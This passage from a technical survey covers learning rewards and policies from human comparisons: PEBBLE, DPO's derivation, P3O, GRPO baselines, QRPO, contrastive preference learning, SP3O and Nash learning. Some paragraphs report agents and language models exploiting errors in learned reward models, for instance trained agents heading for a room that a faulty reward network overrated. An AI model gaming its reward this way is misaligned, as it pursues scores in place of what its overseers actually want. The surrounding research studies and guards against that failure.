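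The bound on the number of comparisons depends heavily on the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.105 at a difference of 2 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, where one behaviour almost always wins, so extending the range from 2 to 5 raises the bound by a factor of about 250. The proof also requires the designer to know the link function and the true reward to be among the candidates.

This method avoids outdated rewards by returning a reward only once it is accurate enough, so an off-policy algorithm can store it and never relabel it. PEBBLE instead returns rough rewards immediately and corrects them later. PEBBLE's approach is more practical, because nobody can keep track of every neural network that fits the data, and a person who judges the same pair a hundred times will probably just repeat the first answer.

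Wang, Liu and Jin also consider learning the full reward before training the agent. They point out that without a good initial dataset, collecting the necessary behaviour is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. This supports the lesson of the failed Pong agent.

### Comparisons or feedback on whole trajectories?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to receive a reward at every step, but a comparison of two trajectories is about their total rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of getting only total rewards from the effect of getting only comparisons.

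In the first setting, the agent receives a numerical score for each complete trajectory. The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in a number of episodes proportional to CH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors and the complexity of the candidate functions. H is the number of steps in an episode. C, the coverability, is small if a single data distribution can cover everything that different policies would do. When Bradley-Terry comparisons replace the scores, the number of episodes grows in the same way, though comparisons may require more episodes by a constant factor that depends on how noisy people's choices are.

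Learning can take far more episodes when only the total reward is given. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems in which the reward depends on d features. The number of episodes needed grows roughly with d² when each step's reward is given, but exponentially when only the total is. In these problems, most of the difficulty would remain even if people gave each trajectory an exact score, so a designer who wanted to reduce it would have to ask about individual steps.

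The 2017 system and PEBBLE fit the reward model first and then treat it as given when they train the agent. Chen and colleagues show that an algorithm that separates the two tasks this way, and explores wherever its value estimates are optimistic, can get stuck and, in the worst case, never collect the data that would correct the reward, no matter how many episodes it runs. Their own algorithm chooses the reward and the value estimates together. PEBBLE may be less likely to get stuck because its early exploration doesn't depend on the reward model, but the guarantee does not cover it.

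### Rewards that fail to train a new agent

An agent that does well during training may make its reward model look good. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether it was by freezing the final reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch.

They used a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, and an off-policy optimiser, SAC. A program answered the queries using the true reward. The number of comparisons stayed the same, but the original agent trained for between 1 million and 8 million time steps, spread over the rounds of queries. For each training length, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. Longer training made the original agents better but the new agents worse.

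McKinney and colleagues suggest that this comes from the mix of clips in the comparison data. An agent trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running and few show the stages between lying on the floor and running, which a new agent has to pass through. With 1 million steps, the clips covered bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly. The effect did not appear in their small grid environments, so it may depend on the task.

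A grid environment did show another cause. The agent had to stay in one of two rooms, and the clips in the comparison data rarely showed the other room. A single reward network sometimes gave very high rewards in that other room by accident, and many new agents went there and earned almost nothing under the true reward. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one. Averaging made little difference to the original agents.

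These results suggest that refitting the reward model also corrects errors that the agent exploits, even though the changing reward makes off-policy learning harder. When an agent starts to exploit an error, the behaviour appears in its next clips, people reject it, and the next refit corrects the reward. Because people judge the agent's own clips, the reward model may be accurate only near the behaviour that agent has produced. An off-policy agent probably needs accuracy over a wider range of behaviour, because relabelling assigns new rewards to everything in the buffer.

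Feedback other than comparisons can also have this weakness. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Reddy and colleagues in which users gave numerical rewards, and the learned reward generalised badly when the training data lacked informative trajectories.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

In the *offline* setting, the designer has recorded behaviour and comparisons but can't let the agent act or ask further questions. A hospital, for example, may have records of past treatments that experts can compare, but it can't let an untrained agent treat patients. The reward model doesn't have to change in this setting, so stored rewards need no relabelling. However, ordinary on-policy learning is impossible because the agent produces no new behaviour.

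Nobody now corrects the agent's mistakes. If the reward model overrates a treatment that isn't in the records, the policy will move towards it, and no new clip will reveal the error. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that theoretical guarantees in this setting depend on caution about what the data don't show. One earlier method keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case improvement over the policy that produced the data.

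Suppose two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. Policy A improves on the recorded behaviour by 8 under one and is worse by 3 under the other. Policy B improves on it by 2 under one and by 1 under the other. A has the better average, but the cautious rule picks B because its worst result is a gain of 1. Measuring improvement over the recorded behaviour also suits comparison feedback, because the unknown constant in the reward cancels out when episodes have equal length.

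Searching through every well-fitting neural network isn't feasible, so Kang and Oh replace the search with a game between two players. One adjusts the reward to make the current policy look worse relative to the recorded behaviour, but incurs a penalty if the differences in reward between trajectories move away from those under the fitted reward. The other improves the policy against this pessimistic reward. Kang and Oh prove a bound on the data needed, provided the recorded trajectories cover the good behaviour well enough. On simulated control tasks, their method performed about as well as the best existing ones.

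*LEASE* (2024) instead applies caution when selecting data. It learns a model of the environment, generates new trajectories with it, and uses the reward model to compare them. It keeps only the comparisons for which the reward model's predictions are confident and vary little. This reduces the number of human answers needed, but a confident reward model can still be wrong.

Offline learning from scores needs the same caution because the records have the same gaps. Comparisons leave more uncertainty about the reward than scores do, so a cautious method usually has to guard against more reward functions.

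### Why language models still use policy gradients

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons first, fit a reward model, and freeze it while the language model trains. Policy gradients are still a standard choice in this setting, and Razin and colleagues used them in their 2025 experiments with Pythia. The 2017 argument can't account for this choice, because stored rewards don't become outdated when the reward model is frozen.

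The way language models work suggests some other reasons, although these are not experimental findings. Reusing old experience helps most when new experience is hard to collect, as it is with a physical robot. A language model produces new experience by writing answers, and a frozen reward model can grade as many as the available compute allows. Old answers to the same prompts are therefore much less useful than old robot trajectories.

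A pretrained language model is also already a policy, since it gives a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. A policy-gradient method can adjust those probabilities directly, while a method like SAC would also need a critic to estimate each token's long-term value. Chen and colleagues note that people judge whole answers, not single tokens, so the critic would have to estimate how much each token contributed to the judgement. A simple policy-gradient method can avoid this by raising or lowering the probability of the whole answer.

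Freezing the reward gives up the correction that refitting provides. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models learned to exploit their reward models, and in which a reward model predicted people's choices less accurately among the answers it scored highest. Language models have some protection that the new HalfCheetah agents lacked. Their training starts from a policy that already writes sensible answers, often close to the ones people compared, and a penalty usually keeps them near that policy.

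Feedback on whole answers doesn't require policy gradients either. Chen and colleagues' algorithm learns action values from all its earlier episodes, and its guarantee covers comparison feedback. But each round requires solving a nested optimisation problem, which they describe as computationally inefficient and which would be even harder to solve with a large language model. So policy gradients are probably a matter of convenience here, as they were for robots once relabelling was available.

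## Optimisers that work from comparisons without a reward model

Most of the optimisers in the last section train on rewards from a reward model, but comparisons determine those rewards only up to an added constant, which often differs between prompts. An optimiser for such data should therefore rely only on differences between rewards. Some methods do this but still get the differences from a reward model, while others train the policy directly on people's choices.

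### Removing the arbitrary constant

The simplest policy-gradient method samples an answer and raises its probability by an amount proportional to its reward. Suppose a language model answers X or Y half the time each, with rewards of 1 and 0. The method adjusts X's logit, a number that controls how probable X is. It adds half the reward when it samples X and subtracts half the reward when it samples Y, so the change is either 0.5 or 0 and averages 0.25. If we add 100 to both rewards, the change is either 50.5 or −50. The average is still 0.25, but the individual updates are about 200 times as noisy.

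The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from the reward, ideally the policy's average reward for that prompt. The average is 0.5 with the first pair of rewards and 100.5 with the second. In both cases X is 0.5 above the average and Y is 0.5 below it, so every update is 0.25 and the constant has no effect. The reward minus the baseline estimates the answer's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the policy's usual answers.

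PPO estimates the baseline with a critic, a second network that predicts the average reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward. If four answers have rewards of 7, 5, 4 and 4, the average is 5 and the advantages are 2, 0, −1 and −1. GRPO then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 1.22 here. Adding 100 to all four rewards or multiplying them by ten doesn't change the result.

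Dividing by the standard deviation therefore removes the scale of the reward separately for each prompt. This can speed up learning when a reward model gives two answers very similar rewards, as in the earlier example where X and Y had rewards of 1 and 0.98. In a group that contains only X's and Y's, the advantages are the same as if the rewards were 1 and 0. But a prompt whose rewards differ only because of the reward model's errors then counts as much as one whose answers really differ in quality.

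Baselines are just as useful when people give scores, since a large average reward makes the updates noisy wherever it comes from.

### PPO and equivalent rewards

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, show that if the baseline is the policy's average reward, the exact policy gradient depends only on differences. If y₁ and y₂ are two answers from the current policy, and π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, the gradient is the average of

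½ (reward of y₁ − reward of y₂) × the gradient of ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)).

The P3O algorithm uses this formula directly. It samples two answers to each prompt, computes the difference between their reward-model scores, and raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other. Like PPO, it limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. It needs no critic because the second answer serves as the baseline.

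Wu and colleagues call two reward functions *equivalent* if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, and call an algorithm *invariant* if it makes identical updates with equivalent rewards. They prove that P3O is invariant and PPO is not. Suppose two answers have rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, and PPO's critic initially predicts 0 for every prompt. PPO raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the second, as it should. With the equivalent rewards 5.5 and 4.5, both rewards are well above the predicted 0, so PPO's initial updates push towards making both answers more probable. The updates would match only if the critic's predictions also rose by 5.

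The theorem assumes the critic starts from the same predictions in both cases, and it doesn't quantify the damage the difference does. The problem should fade as the critic learns the prompt's average reward.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, P3O did better than PPO at summarising Reddit posts and answering questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, P3O's answers to questions beat PPO's 57.0% of the time and the starting model's 69.3% of the time. This advantage may not come from invariance, because P3O also treats the whole answer as one action, whereas PPO updates token by token.

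### Why the scale of the reward still matters

Baselines deal with the constant but not, on their own, with the scale. The scale matters because language model training usually maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the reference policy).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) over the policy's answers, where ρ(y) is the reference policy's probability for answer y. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the best policy for a prompt with three possible answers and β = 1.

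| Answer | Reference policy | Reward | Best policy | Best policy, 5 added to each reward | Best policy, rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2 | 53% | 53% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 29% | 29% | 16% |
| C | 50% | 0 | 18% | 18% | 4% |

Adding 5 to every reward has no effect on the policy, because each answer gains the same amount and the penalty doesn't change. Doubling the rewards moves the policy further from the reference, so the designer has to tune β when the comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards.

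### Deriving direct preference optimisation

The same penalty makes it possible to train a policy without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents DPO, which fits a language model to comparisons with a single loss. The derivation has four steps.

First, the best policy under the penalty has a known formula. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r,

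π(y) = ρ(y) e^(r/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y) e^(r/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 100%. This policy, π*, is the best because the objective for any policy equals β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of that policy from π*. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens when the policy equals π*.

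Second, we can solve the formula for the reward:

r = β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and it has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

Third, we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is the same in both and cancels:

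r₁ − r₂ = β ln(π(y₁)/ρ(y₁)) − β ln(π(y₂)/ρ(y₂)).

In the table, the policy raises the probability of A from 20% to 53%, and ln(0.53/0.20) is 0.97. It lowers the probability of B from 30% to 29%, and ln(0.29/0.30) is −0.03. The difference between these logarithms is 1, the same as the difference between the rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B.

Fourth, the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Putting it into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss,

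−ln σ(β ln(π(w)/ρ(w)) − β ln(π(l)/ρ(l))),

where w is the answer the person preferred, l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function. The only unknown left is the policy, so a designer can train the language model on the comparisons as an ordinary classification problem.

Training raises the probability of w and lowers that of l, weighted by the current policy's implied probability that l is preferred to w. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so the weight is one half for every pair. Rafailov and colleagues report that omitting this weight can make the language model degenerate.

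### What DPO keeps from the reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still fits a reward, β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)). Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward the Bradley-Terry model could fit has an equivalent of this form. In the table, the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.97, −0.03 and −1.03, so each falls by 1.03. The designer doesn't have to set this constant, because it is fixed by the requirement that probabilities add up to 100%.

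DPO therefore still relies on all the premises of the Bradley-Terry model. If people with different aims answer the queries, DPO pools their preferences just as a reward model would. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists two further conditions that the derivation requires. The policy must be flexible enough to take any form, and the reference policy must give every response some probability.

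In DPO, the scale of the rewards directly affects how far training moves the policy. If 73% of people prefer one answer to another, the difference in reward is 1. The loss is then lowest when training has multiplied the odds between the two answers by 2.7 if β is 1, or by 22,000 if β is 0.1. If everyone prefers the first answer, the best-fitting difference is infinite, and training pushes the second answer's probability towards zero, whatever β is. With a separate reward model, safeguards such as early stopping keep the rewards finite, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves. DPO has to apply those safeguards to the policy itself.

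Another weakness of using only differences is that the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose A is preferred to B, and training lowers A from 20% to 10% and B from 30% to 5%, while C, which nobody has judged, rises from 50% to 85%. A's probability has halved and B's has fallen to a sixth, so A has gained relative to B, and with β at 1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.29. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) cites studies that found both probabilities falling in practice, with probability shifting to answers outside the data.

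DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but it can also train on new pairs if someone judges them as the model produces them, which is known as online DPO. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, point out that the source of the data and the training algorithm are separate choices. Stored comparisons also don't need relabelling when the policy changes, because they record what a person preferred rather than a score from an old reward model.

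### Training on a single scored answer

When a prompt has only one scored answer, there is no second answer to subtract, so β ln Z(x) stays in the equation. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that training then has to learn this term explicitly, as a value for each prompt. This brings back a second quantity to estimate, much like PPO's critic.

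Z(x) is also hard to estimate by sampling. It equals the average of e^(r/β) over answers from the reference policy, and when β is small, a few rare answers with very high rewards dominate that average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples.

QRPO avoids the problem by changing the reward. It replaces each answer's score with its *quantile*, the share of the reference policy's answers to that prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores were, so Z is always β(e^(1/β) − 1), or about 2,200 when β is 0.1. We can then calculate how far training should move each answer's probability.

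| Quantile of the answer | Target probability relative to the reference policy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.07 times |

Training minimises the squared gap between β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) and its target. Before training, the designer has to generate and score several reference answers for each prompt, and more reference answers give better results.

The basic version of QRPO starts from scores but uses only their order. It converts each answer's score to a quantile, which is the chance that the answer scores at least as well as a random answer from the reference policy. A designer could also estimate this chance by having people compare the answer with random answers from that policy. Matrenok and colleagues also let designers transform the quantile to change the shape of the reward.

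The method was tested on LeetCode programming problems, where an answer's score is the share of test cases its code passes. All methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.9% |
| Imitating correct answers | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

SimPO is another method that trains directly on comparisons. REBEL takes two scored answers to the same prompt and fits the difference between their values of β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) to the difference between their scores. Matrenok and colleagues argue that turning pass rates into comparisons loses information, which is consistent with QRPO's lead over DPO. That loss can't fully explain the lead, though, because REBEL uses the full difference in scores and still did worse than DPO.

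REBEL also shows that Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO, whenever the data contain two answers to the same prompt, whether the answers come with scores or a choice between them. Comparisons supply answers in pairs, while scores may come one at a time.

### Contrastive preference learning

Z(x) doesn't cancel if the two behaviours start from different situations, because each starting point has its own Z. DPO therefore can't be used directly on most robot clips. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by starting from the regret model, in which people judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available.

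The negative of a step's regret is its *optimal advantage*, the value of the action taken minus the value of the state, assuming the best behaviour afterwards. The value of the state has already been subtracted, so clips from different states are comparable. Hejna and colleagues also assume that the agent earns a bonus of strength α for acting unpredictably, as in SAC. Under that assumption, the best policy satisfies

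optimal advantage = α ln π(action in that state).

A designer can therefore replace the unknown advantages in the regret model with the policy's own log-probabilities. Suppose a policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the two actions in another clip 0.3 and 0.2. The clips' action probabilities multiply to 0.30 and 0.06, so with α at 1 and no discounting, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.06), or 83%. If the person prefers it, training raises the probabilities of its actions relative to those in the other clip, without using a reward model, critic or policy gradient.

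As in DPO, the constant is fixed because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 100%, and adding a nonzero constant to all the advantages would change that total. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model, the method finds the best policy.

With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions no clip contains. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to measure each probability relative to a reference policy, as DPO does.

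A second objection concerns what regret means. Suppose the best possible return from some state is 10, and a robot takes a first step that keeps 10 possible, but its policy is poor and will earn only 4 from there. The optimal advantage of that step is 0, because the step itself lost nothing. If regret means how much worse the robot will actually do than the best policy, it is 6. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that Hejna and colleagues treat these two quantities as the same, and that training can therefore mistake a poor policy's behaviour for optimal behaviour. It proposes accounting for which policy produced each clip.

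### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people judge by regret, an ordinary reward model estimates each step's optimal advantage instead of its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the effects of using these estimates as rewards.

An agent can act on such numbers without further training. If the model gives 0 to a steady step, −2 to a lunge and −5 to sitting down, the agent should take the steady step. Adding a constant to all three numbers doesn't change this choice.

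The usual procedure instead runs reinforcement learning with the learned advantages as rewards. If the advantages are exact, the best action in every state gets a reward of 0 and the best policies stay the same. The agent can also learn faster, because each advantage already reflects the action's long-term consequences. In small grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with learned advantages than with the true reward.

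The estimated advantage of the best action in a state may be slightly above or below 0, and these errors add up. If an agent can walk in a circle and each lap earns a total of 0.1, it can collect an unlimited undiscounted return by never finishing the task. If every possible loop has a negative total, the agent will always try to finish, even in a task where it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. Acting directly on the numbers performed differently from using them as rewards in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those. Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode brought the highest number in each state closer to 0. A program that followed the regret model supplied all the preferences, so the runs don't test whether people judge by regret.

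An agent with only a few possible actions can pick the one with the highest advantage. A language model can't list every answer it might give, so it still needs an optimiser to find answers with a high advantage. Standard chatbot training code treats each reply as a separate task and ignores the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues note that this is hard to justify if the reward model's output is a reward, but makes sense if it is an advantage, which already takes later turns into account.

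### Segments from different starting states

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) remove the reward model altogether and extend P3O to short segments that begin in different states, in environments where actions can have random effects. Like Hejna and colleagues, they assume that people consider more than the rewards within a segment. But they replace regret with the sum of those rewards and a rough guess of how well the same policy will do afterwards. This is easier to judge than regret because the person doesn't have to know what the best policy would be.

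Each round of training has three steps:

1. The current policy produces a set of trajectories, which the system cuts into segments of equal length and pairs at random.
2. People judge each pair several times. If they prefer the first segment in 40 of 50 answers, the inverse of the logistic function turns this 80% into a return difference D of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.
3. The system updates the policy to increase D multiplied by the factor by which the update has changed the probability of the first segment's actions. A second factor reflects how earlier updates have changed the second segment's probability.

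If D is 1.39 and an update makes each of five actions 5% more probable, the factor is 1.05⁵, or 1.28. The loss is clipped as in PPO, so raising an action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. The system also uses each pair in reverse order with −D, which makes the actions in the worse segment less probable.

A segment may win only because it started in a better state. This adds noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it, because the starting state doesn't depend on the actions that follow. Its effect averages out over many pairs, as a constant baseline does in the ordinary policy gradient. Assmus and colleagues prove that the gradient from segments is a scaled version of the gradient from whole trajectories, provided that the policy hasn't been updated since it generated the segments.

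Comparisons of short segments depend heavily on the judge's guess about what comes next, while long segments yield fewer pairs from the same amount of footage, which makes the estimates noisier. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with the amount of footage the judge could see, as the theory predicts.

### Tests of SP3O and the cost of repeated queries

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with online DPO, P3O and ZPG, none of which uses a reward model. ZPG is a *zeroth-order* method. It makes a small random change to the policy, gets a comparison of how the two versions behave, and moves towards the preferred one, without calculating a gradient from the actions. Each method trained three simulated robots for 100 updates, with results averaged over 100 runs.

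| Robot | As episodes get longer, average reward per step... |
|---|---|
| Ant | rises with SP3O and online DPO, stays level with P3O, falls with ZPG |
| HalfCheetah | stays level with SP3O and P3O, falls with online DPO and ZPG |
| Swimmer | rises with SP3O, falls with the other three |

With the longest episodes, SP3O did best on all three robots for at least one of the three segment lengths tried. The other methods had no such setting to vary, which gives SP3O some advantage. The simulated judge also used the actual rewards from later in the trajectory, which a person who saw only the segment would have to guess.

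The methods received the same amount of footage but different numbers of comparisons. With episodes of 1,000 steps, online DPO and P3O compare 45 pairs of whole trajectories per update. Cutting that footage into 20-step segments gives 2,250 pairs. The program compared each pair 50 times to estimate the percentages, making 112,500 comparisons per update and more than 11 million over the whole run, whereas the robots in the 2017 experiments learned from 700. A person taking four seconds per comparison would need about 12,500 hours to make the 11 million.

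Even 50 answers don't determine D precisely. If 40 of them favour the first segment, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.35, and if all 50 do, the estimate is infinite. One person tends to repeat the same answer, so the designer needs many judges. Their disagreement may reflect different aims rather than the size of the difference.

Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs extensive feedback throughout training and suggest using SP3O where feedback is easy to get, for example from another AI system. They also suggest a learned model of preferences to reduce the number of queries, but note that this model could have the same problems as a reward model.

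Their second experiment did not use repeated answers. They trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, using a program that measures toxicity to compare single sentences. SP3O used +1 or −1 in place of D, so it ignored the size of the difference. For a given distance from the original model, its text was less toxic than online DPO's and about as toxic as P3O's. When the model wrote longer passages, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer steps, while the other two methods became slower.

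### Policies that no other policy beats

All the methods so far assume that people's choices reflect an underlying reward or advantage. If preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A), no reward or advantage can account for them, but a designer can still look for a policy that does well in direct comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues note that when there are no absolute rewards, theorists look for a *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least 50% of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy.

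Suppose people prefer answer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60%, and C to A 70%. A has the highest average win rate, 60%, so a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks it first. A policy that always gives A would lose to C 70% of the time. The von Neumann winner gives A one time in seven, B two times in seven and C four times in seven. Against a policy that always answers A, its win rate is

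(1/7) × 50% + (2/7) × 10% + (4/7) × 70% = 50%,

and it also wins exactly half its comparisons against B and against C. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists for any finite set of answers.

*Nash learning* searches for this policy by treating training as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can increase its payoff by changing on its own, so each is a von Neumann winner. A network that compares the two answers directly can supply the payoffs, since it can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

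In *self-play*, a single policy writes two or more answers, a judge compares them, and training makes the winners more probable. In effect, an answer's reward is its win rate against the current policy. A policy wins half its comparisons against itself on average, so these rewards have no unknown constant, and the baseline is 50% for every prompt and doesn't need to be estimated.

But the rewards change whenever the policy does. In the example, a policy that mostly answers A will learn to answer C, which beats A. Once it mostly answers C, B has the highest win rate, and once it mostly answers B, A does. The policy can cycle through these answers indefinitely. With suitable small updates, the average of the policies over time approaches the von Neumann winner, even if the latest policy doesn't. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy dampens the cycling, but it shifts the equilibrium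 towards that reference.

If people's choices follow a single reward, the best answer beats every other answer and both approaches choose it. The approaches can differ when people disagree. In the earlier example, 60% of people ranked three answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. The Bradley-Terry reward favours B, while the von Neumann winner is A, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. Choosing the von Neumann winner can therefore let a majority with a slight preference completely outvote a minority with a strong one. Even so, Gölz and colleagues found that the worst-case loss in average satisfaction is smaller with this kind of policy than with the usual reward-model method.

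### Does removing the reward model improve results?

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO using a reward model, on language models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO was better at controlling the sentiment of text, and matched or improved on PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It is also simpler, since the designer trains one network without generating new answers during training.

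Wu and colleagues report less favourable results for DPO. They used P3O and online DPO to train policies on questions from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The DPO policy's answers beat the P3O policy's in 49.5% of comparisons judged by a reward model, practically a tie, but in only 45.4% of those judged by GPT-4. On the summarisation task, DPO moved about 25% further from the reference policy than P3O to reach the same reward. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is because DPO's updates head towards its final policy without ensuring that each step improves the balance between reward and distance. Both methods learned from a reward model's judgements in these experiments, so the results compare two ways of using a reward model.

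Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on a simulated robot arm that learned from camera images. The method matched earlier ones based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast and using a quarter as many parameters. When the data contained more comparisons of the same clips, it did better on five of the six tasks. It replaces both the usual preference model and the reward model, so either change could explain the gains.

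*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a result in the other direction. Its algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, draws two rewards from it, and collects a comparison between the behaviours that would be best under each. The algorithm outperformed DPO and IPO, a related direct method, in two test environments, but it could collect new comparisons in addition to the fixed set that DPO and IPO were limited to.

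Access to new judgements may matter more than whether a method uses a reward model. Online DPO learns from the policy's latest answers, so it needs new judgements throughout training. In the toxicity experiment, online DPO and P3O needed 8 comparisons at each of 2,000 steps, or 16,000 in all, and a program supplied them. A reward model fitted to a few thousand human comparisons could grade that many new answers without further human judging, though its grades become less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers that people judged.

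## How the design changes with other kinds of feedback

A designer could replace comparisons with scores, demonstrations, rankings, corrections, natural-language comments or automatic checks. Each needs its own loss and changes what a query consists of. The choice affects the optimiser much less, because a reward model outputs one number per step whatever kind of feedback it learned from.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

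Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback with a single formula. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person usually picks an option that leads to a high reward. To apply this idea, called *reward-rational choice*, the designer lists the options the person had and works out which robot behaviour each one stands for. Every option then has a reward, and the probability that the person picks option c is

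P(c) = e^(β × reward of c) / (the sum of e^(β × reward) over all the options).

A larger β means fewer mistakes. If an option stands for several behaviours, its reward is their average.

In a pairwise comparison, the options are the two clips, and the reward of each option is the reward of that clip. With β at 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The formula also covers feedback that doesn't look like a comparison. Suppose a robot is heading for a vase and somebody presses its off switch. Their two options were to press the switch or do nothing. If stopping on the spot has a reward of 0 and breaking the vase has a reward of −3, the formula with β at 1 gives a 95% probability that the person will press the switch.

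| Feedback | Options the person has | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have performed | The performance itself |
| Push on a robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned movement, bent to follow the push |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
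| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | All behaviours that fit the words |
| Reward or punishment | Plus or minus | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

Adding the same constant to the reward of every option multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the probabilities don't change. Demonstrations, corrections and instructions therefore don't determine this constant, and neither do comparisons.

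One advantage of comparisons is that the designer knows exactly what the options were, whereas with a demonstration the designer has to guess. For example, someone steering the one-legged robot with a joystick might make it hop because they can't manage a backflip. If the designer's list of options includes the backflip, the formula treats the hop as evidence that the person prefers hopping. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong set of options can make the reward estimate worse.

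They justify the formula with a maximum entropy argument like the one for the Bradley-Terry model, but that argument isn't evidence that people choose this way either.

### Demonstrations

Suppose a robot can cross a room by four routes with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a person demonstrates the best one. With β at 1, the formula gives this choice a probability of 64%, so the loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.44. Reducing the loss raises the reward of the demonstrated route and lowers the rewards of the other three, with the largest reduction for the second-best route. One demonstration therefore provides some of the information that three comparisons would.

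A real robot has too many possible trajectories to sum over. Jeon and colleagues list several approximations, including one that estimates the sum from a sample of trajectories. If the sample comes from the current policy, the reward changes during training, so the 2017 argument for policy gradients applies even when the feedback includes no comparisons.

To ask for a demonstration, the designer chooses a situation to perform in, such as a starting point and a goal, rather than clips to compare. The agent doesn't need to have produced any good behaviour yet. Demonstrations also allow imitation learning, which needs neither a reward nor reinforcement learning.

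### Corrections and language

In the simplest kind of correction, a person supplies an improved version of a trajectory the robot has produced, and the system records the new version as better than the original. This is a pairwise comparison in which the person made one of the clips, so the logistic loss still applies. The designer chooses only the original clip. The agent doesn't have to discover the better behaviour by chance, but somebody has to be able to produce it.

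When a person corrects a robot arm by pushing it, the push changes the arm's position at only one moment, so the system needs an extra step to turn it into a full trajectory. It can keep the two ends of the planned movement fixed and bend the rest smoothly through the new position. Jeon and colleagues note that in most work on such corrections, the robot changes its movement without updating its reward, so it may need the same push again the next day.

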